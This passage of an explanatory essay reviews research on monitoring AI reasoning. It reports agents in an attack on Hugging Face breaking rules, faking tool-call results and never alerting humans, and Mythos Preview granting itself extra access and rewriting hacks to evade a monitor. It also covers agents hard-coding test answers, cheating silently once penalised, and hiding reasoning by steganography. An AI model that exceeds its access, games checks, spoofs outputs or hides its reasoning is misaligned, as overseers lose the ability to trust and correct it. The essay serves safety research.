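The chains of thought also showed that agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the message board for permission, and dropped the idea after a different agent vetoed it as social engineering. METR found only three to six cases where an agent thought about alerting a human, and none where it tried to.

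The record of the agents' actions was not always more reliable than their written reasoning. The agents developed ways to fake tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another or returned a false result. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked.

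The agents didn't seem inclined to falsify their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned to disregard the possibility of scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. That would support the policy of leaving reasoning ungraded, but METR also considers other explanations, such as what the agents had read about the benchmark.

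OpenAI likewise found the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about such deception. But OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, whereas METR found altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two accounts may be describing different logs.

Access to the agents' reasoning didn't settle every question about their motives. OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted information about the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, METR's classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

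Even with the raw text, the investigators often couldn't tell what an agent meant, because much of the text was clipped and full of private shorthand. In its report, METR marked which parts of its paraphrases were guesses, and it left out one passage because nobody was sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty raw excerpts, so readers have to trust most of the interpretation.

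The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, often millions of tokens each, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving automatic checks. This is weaker evidence than the confessions, because finding no plan to deceive people could mean that the agent had none, that it didn't write the plan down, or that GPT-5.6 Sol missed it. The investigators also couldn't test whether the stated reasons were the real ones by changing a prompt and running the agents again, because OpenAI had locked the main model away after the incident. As Henry points out, neither METR nor OpenAI reports any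 attempt to examine the model's activations.

OpenAI says, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor wasn't running at the time, and OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight. Monitoring the agents' actions might have been enough. OpenAI reports that its system for reviewing tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack, an ordinary security alarm led staff to find agents using the repository as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

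### A test that could settle it

Guan and colleagues have come closest to testing this dispute, by comparing monitoring of the chain of thought with monitoring of actions. Their tests would also work for a monitor that reads activations. A fuller experiment would give one monitor the agent's actions and activations, give a second monitor the same evidence plus the chain of thought, and compare how much misbehaviour each catches at the same rate of false alarms. If the second monitor caught nothing extra, the sceptics would be right in practice, and an English-only rule would add nothing to oversight. If it consistently caught misbehaviour that the first one missed, the rule would be worth having even if the text was an imperfect account of the computation.

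Researchers could test whether the written reasoning affects what the agent does by editing it. Suppose the invoice agent writes that it will return the three expected totals. They could replace that sentence with one that rejects the idea, let the agent finish 50 times, and see how often it still hard-codes the totals. If the rate hardly changed, the sentence at most reported a decision made elsewhere. A large drop would show that the agent was using what it had written.

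A test of the argument from necessity has to use misbehaviour that the model fails at when it can't write out its reasoning, such as an attack that takes many steps to plan. The argument would fail if models regularly carried out such plans while a competent monitor found no sign of them in their chains of thought. Easy cheats can't test it, because supporters of monitoring already accept that a model may carry them out without writing anything down.

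## What happens when the content of reasoning is graded

If a monitor can catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, developers will be tempted to use it in training to penalize the model for planning to cheat. OpenAI's test suite can't show the effect of doing so, because it measures models whose reasoning the company mostly tried to leave alone. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They measured how well a monitor caught one cheating agent, then made the monitor's verdict part of another agent's reward.

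### OpenAI's two experiments

The agent in the first experiment was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, and was still being trained. In each task, it had to add a feature to a code repository so that all the unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) would pass. During training, it discovered two cheats that worked on almost every task. One exploited a bug to end the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the test software skip tests.

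The monitor was GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming than the agent. Baker and colleagues gave it a simple prompt to look for signs that the agent had bypassed the tests. They compared a version given the agent's actions and final outputs with one also given its chain of thought. Both cheats left recognisable strings in the code, so a simple text search could later identify the attempts that used them.

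| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together | Alarms that matched either cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column probably makes both monitors look worse than they were, because they were looking for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only two kinds. The monitor with the chain of thought also flagged cheats that worked on a single problem. In one, the agent wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a checking function so that it always returned true. Staff and the monitor spotted the early exits at about the same time, but the monitor found the skipped tests first.

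In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on tasks that made cheating easy to measure. The agent could edit the tests and the testing software, although it was instructed not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other cheats, including the invoice agent's hard-coded totals. The GPT-4o monitor now received only the chain of thought.

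Baker and colleagues first trained an agent that was rewarded only for passing tests. It cheated more as training went on, but it did so openly in its reasoning, and by the middle of training the monitor caught nearly every cheat. They then trained an agent that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. When it cheated, it typically wrote about plausible repairs and files worth checking, then changed a test to make it pass.

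Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter on finished agents, drawing up to 32 attempts at a task until the monitor accepted one. By the middle of training, the agent trained only on tests often used up all 32 attempts because it kept writing out plans to cheat. The agent trained against the monitor could always produce an attempt that the monitor accepted. For roughly the first quarter of training, its accepted attempts included more genuine solutions than the other agent's and no more cheating. After that, cheating quickly became more common among its accepted attempts, while it stayed rare among those of the agent trained only on tests.

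A developer who could see this turning point could stop training there and keep the gains. Baker and colleagues could see it only because they had built tasks with a separate measure of cheating. On ordinary tasks, a developer couldn't tell whether alarms fell because the agent had stopped cheating or because it had learned not to mention cheating in its reasoning.

The cheats in this experiment were simple, and a monitor that saw the agent edit a test would have caught many of them. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheats to be harder to hide, at least for now. *Monitorability Is Trainable* has since reproduced the result in a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter open model trained against a monitor. The selected version cheated on 86.3% of a set of programming problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those cheats. After further training meant to make the reasoning more informative,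 the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats.

### Why a penalty can favour silence

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the invoice agent earns one point for passing the tests and loses one point if the monitor flags it. An honest repair passes 20% of the time and is never flagged. Hard-coding the totals always passes. The monitor flags 95% of hard-coding attempts when the agent writes that it will hard-code the totals, but only 10% when it doesn't write this.

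| What the agent does | Expected reward from tests alone | With the monitor's penalty | If the monitor flags 85% of silent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hard-codes and says so | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard-codes silently | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

As Pachocki warned, the penalty makes open cheating the worst choice and silent cheating by far the best. Honesty is the best choice only in the last column, where the monitor catches most of the cheating that the agent doesn't mention.

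These numbers may also explain why the penalty worked at first. Suppose that when the penalty begins, the agent is honest in half of its attempts, cheats openly in 49% and cheats silently in 1%. The average reward is about 0.13. Training strengthens whatever scores above average, so honest repairs become more common, mostly replacing open cheating. Silent cheating grows much faster in proportion, but it is so rare at the start that it takes a while to become noticeable.

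They may also explain why Baker and colleagues' agent still did some honest work. On an easy task where an honest attempt passes 95% of the time, the average reward for honesty is 0.95, which is higher than the reward for silent cheating even with the weak monitor.

In general, honest work earns more than silent cheating when

c × (d − f) > 1 − p,

where c is the cost of a flag, d is the share of silent cheats that the monitor flags, f is the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and p is the chance that honest work passes. In the invoice example, d − f has to exceed 80%. At 85% detection, a false alarm rate of 10% is enough to undo the benefit, because honest work then earns 0.10 and silent cheating 0.15.

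A harsher penalty helps only if the monitor can distinguish silent cheating from honest work. If the monitor catches 10% of silent cheating and never flags honest work, the penalty for a flag would have to exceed eight points. If it also flags 10% of honest attempts, no penalty is large enough.

The condition is hardest to meet on difficult tasks. If an honest repair passes 2% of the time, the monitor has to catch over 98% of silent cheats. On an impossible task, honesty earns no reward, so even perfect detection only makes cheating equally unrewarding. Impossible tasks do occur in practice, including some of the tasks before the Hugging Face attack.

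A monitor that reads only the chain of thought is unlikely to reach 85%, because silent cheating doesn't appear there. The evidence has to come from the agent's actions or its code. But a developer who can catch 85% of cheats from the code alone can penalise those and leave the reasoning ungraded. Open and silent cheating would then both earn 0.15, so honesty would earn the most and the agent would gain nothing by hiding its plan. Penalising the reasoning is therefore safest when the developer can already catch most cheats without it, which is also when the developer least needs to do it.

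Developers also can't rely on a detection rate measured before training. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes testing part of the system that monitors its training runs for reward hacking. The monitor caught about 90% of the realistic test hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them less noticeable. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

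Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train against this monitor. Including the monitor's score in the reward would make the test much more realistic. The agent wouldn't see the monitor's reasoning, but it would get far more than 50 attempts, with a score for each.

Another way to remove the incentive to cheat is to stop rewarding task completion. During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than its task allowed or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training environments that penalise these actions but don't reward completing the task, because that reward might encourage more covert versions of the same behaviour. In the invoice example, without the point for passing, honest work scores 0, open cheating −0.95 and silent cheating −0.10, so honest work scores highest even with a poor monitor.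 This works only for misbehaviour that developers have anticipated and built environments for, and the model still has to learn its ordinary tasks in environments that reward success.

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought. They acknowledge that this complicates the older view, held by Ought, that supervising the process is safer. As a compromise, they allow that developers could grade only part of the chain of thought and reserve the rest for monitoring. Besides leaving things out, a penalised model might learn to encode its plans in text that looks innocent.

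### When only the output is graded

Even when the monitor is kept out of the reward, pressure on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. Greenblatt suspects that this effect, called spillover, occurs in Anthropic's models. Drori and colleagues (2025) found two ways it can happen. Suppose the company penalises the invoice agent's final report whenever it admits to hard-coded totals, and no grader sees the chain of thought.

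The same network writes the reasoning and the report, so a habit of not mentioning hard-coding in the report may carry over to the reasoning. The reasoning also influences the report, because an agent that has just written out a plan to hard-code the totals is more likely to mention it in the report and lose points. Standard reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole attempt and uses it to adjust the probability of every token, including those in the reasoning. Over many attempts, the agent learns to write reasoning that leads to reports that don't mention hard-coding.

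Each problem has a partial remedy. Developers can use separate models to write the reasoning and the output, or apply a penalty on the output only to the output's tokens. Drori and colleagues found that such measures gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training.

In a 2026 follow-up, Hadida and colleagues tested whether this kind of concealment spreads beyond the task where the model learned it. They trained models in settings where the models could cheat, for example by using leaked information. Models that learned to cheat without writing about it also did so in settings they had never seen. This happened even when training penalised only what the model did after it finished reasoning. If the result holds for large models, a badly designed penalty in one part of a training programme could make a model harder to monitor in others.

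Reasoning can become uninformative even when no penalty discourages the model from mentioning anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions in the prompt:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned its reward by going over it.
- The model had to score two answers that people liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Claude. The reward was highest when it gave Gemini's answer 0.9 and Claude's 0.1.
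- The prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with a reward that matched the instructions. A monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

The models with the flawed rewards learned to follow them in 87% of attempts on average. The monitor flagged only 18% of those. Its g-mean² score for telling which reward a model had been trained on was 0.17, below the 0.25 that flagging by coin toss would average. In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning about how to stay within it.

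This seems to conflict with Baker and colleagues' first result in the second experiment, where an agent trained on test results alone described its cheating openly. The results probably differ because the cheats took different amounts of thought. Baker and colleagues' agent had to work out how to defeat the tests in a particular codebase. Writing too much or favouring Gemini takes no planning, and training rewarded these behaviours on every problem until they became habits. Pachocki's argument that outcome rewards give a model no reason to hide a plan still holds here, but these models also had no reason to mention one.

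The monitor in this study couldn't see the outputs, but anyone with access to them could catch the first cheat by counting the words. The results matter more for flaws that are hard to see in the outputs, such as a judge's bias towards one company's models, where the monitor's scores were close to zero.

Yan and Hewitt found a remedy that doesn't require developers to know the flaw in advance. They had a language model compare attempts that earned different rewards and guess what the reward favoured, then added its guess to the prompts during training. The models being trained began to reason about the real reward, and one wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

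### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying it was continuing its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. A few months later, the company disclosed that it had been training on chains of thought by mistake. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, an error gave the code that computes the reward access to the chain of thought, and in some cases that code included models trained to predict people's preferences. According to Anthropic, the error was confined to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gave no percentage.

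Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The company also disclosed a deliberate exception. It used transcripts from earlier models as training examples, and had screened some of them with filters that had access to the chain of thought.

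There were two earlier incidents, involving Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Redwood Research attributes the exposure of Opus 4's reasoning to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid it. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes, but they were concentrated near the end of training, where they may have had more influence. The problem continued after Mythos Preview. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that reasoning had leaked into at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls should bring this below 0.1%.

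Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relied little on reading the model's reasoning, so protecting the chain of thought wasn't a top priority. The larger worry is that similar mistakes could spoil evidence that a company does rely on. The effects of a leak could also carry over to the next model if developers train it on examples of the earlier model's reasoning.

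When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's automatic detector later found that the company had accidentally graded the reasoning of several GPT-5 models. OpenAI argued that this had done little harm, mainly because the affected graders gave about the same scores with or without the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

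Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but the reviewer described small effects that it could have missed.

Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked it down only for that. The affected grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so this would happen in about 15 attempts per million. (The review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error.) This might teach the model to stop mentioning that it wants power, and the tests behind the monitorability score don't check for that omission.

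A grader might also respond only slightly to the reasoning. OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't, and reworded the grader's prompt to estimate how much disagreement to expect anyway. If rewording alone makes graders disagree 3% of the time, which the reviewer thinks is plausible, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores. The reviewer guesses that training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them came from affected attempts and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those, it would have influenced the reward on 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of the problem has used.

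OpenAI ran experiments that answered part of this objection. In all but one of them, grading the chain of thought affected more samples than in any of the released models, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked didn't change much. The reviewer found this convincing for those features, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a tendency to mention a rare bad motive might respond to training at a very different speed.

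Even in the worst of these scenarios, Redwood Research expects the model would usually still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out. The AI company would lose advance warning that the model had bad motives, and the chance to study those motives. Greenblatt similarly thinks that training Anthropic's models on the chain of thought mostly changes whether they write down things they don't need to, and does little to help them solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

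How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but it supported some claims with evidence it didn't share. The reviewer says the report would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence selectively. The reviewer also warns outside critics against concentrating on accidental grading, because training on older models' text and spillover from outputs could plausibly do more damage.

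### How much pressure is too much

OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought, which leaves open how much weak pressure is acceptable. Baker and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because it applied strong pressure: the monitor's verdict could cancel the whole reward on every attempt. The leaks applied far weaker pressure, but over much more training.

To compare the two, researchers need a common measure of pressure. Redwood Research's reviewer suggests scoring the same attempts with and without the chain of thought, then dividing the average difference by the normal spread of the rewards. The reviewer also assumes that weak pressure adds up across attempts, so if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward (measured by standard deviation), a million attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100 attempts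 in which the reasoning determined the entire reward. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but also knows of no strong test of it.

Researchers could test whether small experiments with strong pressure predict the effect of a weak leak in a large training run. They could take one model and a set of tasks on which they can detect cheating without reading the reasoning, as Baker and colleagues did. In one group of runs, the monitor's verdict would decide the reward on 10,000 attempts. In another, it would shift the reward by 1% on a million attempts, and a third group would leave the monitor out. If the first two groups ended up equally hard to monitor, the small experiments could be used to predict the leak's effect, but otherwise they would be of little use for this.

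The researchers would then increase the total pressure in steps and record how often the model cheats and what share of cheats the monitor catches. The limit is the pressure at which the monitor starts to miss cheats it would have caught in the runs without pressure. They would have to repeat this with larger models to see whether the limit moves predictably. Baker and colleagues don't know whether concealment would appear suddenly, or at the same time in every kind of task, so the tests should include tasks not used in training.

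The experiment also has to cover rare statements, which the reviewer thinks OpenAI's tests could have missed. Researchers could train the model to mention a harmless but unusual motive in one attempt in a thousand, then penalise it slightly each time it does. If the mentions disappeared long before the monitor began to miss ordinary cheats, a steady monitorability score would be poor evidence that a leak had done no harm.

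Anthropic's accident allows an easier test, because the error affected only certain kinds of task. A reader of Redwood Research's post wondered whether Mythos Preview controls its chain of thought differently on those tasks than on software engineering. A clear difference would suggest that the error had an effect. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had none, because Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can spread from one kind of task to another. Repeating part of the training without the error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, would give a cleaner comparison. Only the companies can do that at full scale, and they treat the amount of reinforcement learning behind their models as a trade secret.

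## Whether readable text can hide encoded reasoning

A model trained against a monitor might leave its plans out of the chain of thought, or it might keep them there in a form that only the model can use. The second possibility is the main objection to form constraints. The invoice agent, for example, could obey an English-only rule while writing text that reads like ordinary debugging but also encodes its plans.

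### Three kinds of encoded reasoning

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) divides encoded reasoning into linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning. In linguistic drift, words change meaning and new expressions appear until the text reads like an unfamiliar dialect. If the invoice agent came to write "lantern the three" to mean "return the stored totals", a monitor would detect that the phrase was odd but not what it meant.

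Schulz expects drift to have several causes. Outcome rewards don't favour ordinary language, so a model may slowly drift from it, much as isolated groups of people do. Length penalties reward compressed wording, and a monitor that punishes one topic may push the model to find other words for it. But developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point in reinforcement learning. The model also has to write answers that people understand, which makes a second language for reasoning inefficient.

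Steganographic text looks normal because it hides information in choices that seem arbitrary, such as which of two synonyms to use. The most likely cause of steganography is a monitor that penalises anything suspicious or incomprehensible, because the model then can't state its plan or write it in an obvious code. A strict enough rule against drift could therefore encourage it. A model might also encode its reasoning deliberately to escape oversight. Schulz would expect such a model to start with drift, which is easier because the text doesn't also have to carry an ordinary meaning.

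Alien reasoning uses concepts that people don't have. Reading it would be like reading a proof in very abstract mathematics without the training. The model isn't hiding anything. Schulz expects the problem only in very capable models, where reasoning that people can follow would limit their performance.

Weaker models already find it hard to use stronger models' reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models unfinished chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could complete the tasks. Reasoning from the best-performing and most efficient models helped least. Skipped steps could explain this result just as well as unfamiliar concepts.

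### How much information wording can carry

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a passage has 40 places where the writer can choose freely between two equivalent wordings. The passage then has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible versions, so the choice of wording can carry at most 40 bits. This is enough to encode two invoice totals below $10,000, since each total, to the cent, is one of a million possible amounts and takes about 20 bits.

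The real capacity is usually lower, because two wordings are seldom equally natural. If people use one wording 90% of the time, and the model has to match that frequency to avoid looking odd, each choice carries only 0.47 bits, and all 40 choices together carry about 19 bits.

Now suppose a second model paraphrases the passage before the first model reads it again, and makes each of the 40 choices by tossing a coin. The new wording doesn't depend on the old, so none of the 40 bits survive. Even a careless paraphraser removes most of them. If e is the chance that a wording ends up different from the original, each choice can still carry

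1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) bits.

A paraphraser that redraws each choice half the time changes a quarter of them, so e is 0.25 and the whole passage carries at most 7.5 bits. If it redraws each choice 90% of the time, the limit is 0.3 bits. These figures assume the model has no information about which choices the paraphraser redrew.

The paraphraser has to preserve the meaning, because the model needs it to finish its task. If the agent writes that invoice 7 shows the bug, a good paraphrase has to mention invoice 7. But if any of eight invoices would have shown the bug equally well, the choice among them can carry three bits, and every accurate paraphrase preserves them. To remove them, the paraphraser would have to pick another invoice and redo the agent's analysis.

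Roger and Greenblatt (2023) ran an early test of paraphrasing in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They first showed that a model could benefit from encoded reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political answers that matched a user's views, which it had to infer from a biography. Models that answered directly matched the views 54% of the time. Models taught to encode the intermediate result in innocuous wording reached 80%, while a control model that used the same wordings at random did no better than direct answers. Even with explicit training in the code, the models failed to learn it properly in two of six runs.

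To test the defence, they wrote programs that hid random messages in a language model's answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the messages. They estimated capacity from how often a message survived intact. For example, if a 30-bit message got through 5% of the time and was otherwise scrambled, the capacity would be about 1.2 bits. The defence worked best when they told the paraphraser to keep only what helped to answer the question and penalised answers that looked abnormal. Even the best encoding schemes then carried no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

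At that rate, the invoice agent would need almost 7 kilobytes of text, or over 1,000 words, to hide one 20-bit total. But hiding a decision to hard-code the totals takes only one bit. Paraphrasing therefore protects better against long hidden plans than against simple cheats.

The result also depends on having a paraphraser that is too weak to recognise and preserve a hidden message but capable enough to preserve the reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt warn that such a paraphraser may become hard to find if the strongest models become far more capable than the models developers can trust. They also tested general instructions and maths questions rather than code, where a paraphraser may not know whether it can safely swap two steps.

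A model can learn to get around a paraphraser used during its training. Schulz cites an experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still learned to pass hidden messages. One alternative is to train without the paraphraser and add it only when the model is in use. If performance doesn't fall, the model probably wasn't encoding much of its reasoning in the wording.

Researchers ran a related check on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. They had another model paraphrase 10,000 of its correct maths solutions, then trained copies of its base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. Copies trained on the paraphrases did about as well on competition problems as those trained on the originals, so the original reasoning probably didn't rely on hidden information in its wording.

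### When a penalty taught models to use substitutes

A developer might ban certain words from a model's reasoning to make it presentable or to discourage a behaviour. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues tested what happens when the model needs those words for its task. When they penalised particular strings in the chain of thought, the models learned to use other strings in their place.

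Skaf and colleagues found that the text still had a causal effect on the answer, which is evidence that the models had not moved the reasoning into their activations and written the substitutes for no purpose. The models also used substitutes for names that training had never penalised.

The penalty constrained content, whereas an English-only rule would have given the models no reason to avoid those words. The finding so far supports the objection to form constraints only where developers also punish content, for example by combining an English-only rule with a list of forbidden topics.

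Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) disagree in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, because the reasoning stayed legible and wasn't hidden in text about something else. A careful reader could probably work out many of the substitutes from context, but a monitor that searched for the banned words would miss them.

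### How hard it is to reason in code

Replacing a few words is much easier for a model than reasoning entirely in a cipher. *All Code, No Thought*, a 2025 study, had models solve maths problems while reasoning in ciphers. The models could often translate a cipher into English accurately, but they became much less accurate at maths when they had to reason in it. They did best with ciphers that were common in pretraining data.

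Steganography is harder still, because the text also has to make sense as something else. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested hiding separately from reasoning. In one test, 34 models were given a number sequence in the prompt and had to hide it inside an ordinary answer. Claude Opus 4.5 hid four digits without a mistake 54% of the time, and it hid eight digits perfectly when each number was a single digit. No model hid 16 or more digits without a mistake.

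In another test, five models had to solve a problem secretly while answering an unrelated question. Karpov selected problems that each model could solve with written reasoning but not without it. A hidden solution counted as a success only if all of the following held:

- the hidden answer was correct;
- a monitor didn't detect it;
- the model failed the same problem when it answered directly;
- the model also failed when it wrote 400 full stops before answering.

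The full stops give a model room for extra computation but no words to reason with. The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and task, and zero for most of them. All five models solved more of these problems after writing full stops than through undetected hidden reasoning.

Karpov used prompting, but training might bring out more of the ability. Schulz and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked examples as well as prompting. They compared three skills: hiding a message the model had been given, reasoning in an undisguised code, and reasoning steganographically. In the main reinforcement learning experiment, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had to track something with two possible states through five steps.

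The model learned the undisguised code almost immediately and learned to hide messages within about a hundred training steps. When it had to reason steganographically, it still encoded only 69% of the values correctly after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think it worked out the first values in its activations and then hid the results, without using the hidden text to reason.

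Fine-tuning worked better, but steganographic reasoning still took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as message hiding, and some models did not learn it within the time allowed. Schulz and colleagues suggest that it is difficult because the network has to read the last hidden value, update it and hide the result within one forward pass, while continuing a sensible answer to another question.

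One clear exception was a packing puzzle, in which the visible answer consists of many attempts that are supposed to be arbitrary. GPT-5.5 kept track of 24 hidden steps without any training, which none of the other eight models could do. It got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it answered without reasoning. A much larger Qwen model was told what code to use, and it learned to use that code for this puzzle when training rewarded only the final answer.

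Schulz and colleagues also changed one hidden value in the trained models' text. Past the first few steps, the successful models either carried the error forward or lost track, so they were probably using the hidden text to compute. This exception matters for coding agents, whose work involves many choices that don't affect the result.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in the model. This finding is weak by itself, because successful steganography looks like ordinary text. It is more convincing alongside experiments in which models struggle to learn steganography even when researchers try to teach it.

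Schulz and colleagues give two other possible reasons why nobody has yet seen steganographic reasoning in a released model. Current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, and models may have too little control over what they write there. Astra's greater control over its own reasoning weakens the second explanation. Steganographic reasoning may also become less difficult for models. Average accuracy in Karpov's message-hiding test rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, and Schulz and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on models below the frontier.

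### Odd passages that nobody trained for

Researchers have much more evidence of unplanned drift. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and METR's investigators struggled to understand the private shorthand of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain how outcome rewards can allow this. They define language drift as

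drift(model) = average over prompts x of D_KL(human text given x ‖ model's text given x).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is large when the model gives a very low probability to text that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift, but training on outcome rewards does not, because those rewards ignore the wording.

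The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible. The measure can also overstate the problem. If a model stopped using some common expressions altogether, its drift would be very large even if everything it still wrote was plain English.

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models on school maths problems, using either outcome rewards or worked solutions. Other models read part of each chain of thought, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned from outcome rewards was harder to follow, even between versions of similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to learn something new.

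Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with different random seeds also became worse at following one another's reasoning after outcome training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run changed the model's reasoning in a different way, so even a closely related model might make a poor monitor. But their test can't fully distinguish a private dialect from muddled reasoning. In one of their examples, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could simply be a mistake.

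### Whether the odd passages do any work

Jose found in 2025 that frontier reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages within otherwise sound reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing those passages made the models considerably less accurate. They take this as a sign that the text is legible to the models even though people can't read it.

The passages might instead give the network extra computation, as Karpov's full stops did, or removing them might leave an unfamiliar gap that disrupts the model's reasoning. A better test would replace each odd passage with equally long filler. If accuracy stayed the same, the particular words wouldn't matter. If it fell, and a plain-English version restored it, the passage probably carried meaning that a reader could in principle recover.

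The forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that much of the apparent drift in models' reasoning imitates human notes. As DeepSeek V3.2 worked through puzzles about ordering events named after animals, it dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg". A new, more efficient language should use fewer tokens, but "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a 92-token passage of this shorthand shrank to 89 when written out in full. The model also sometimes inserted Chinese words with typing errors typical of people who enter Chinese phonetically on a keyboard.

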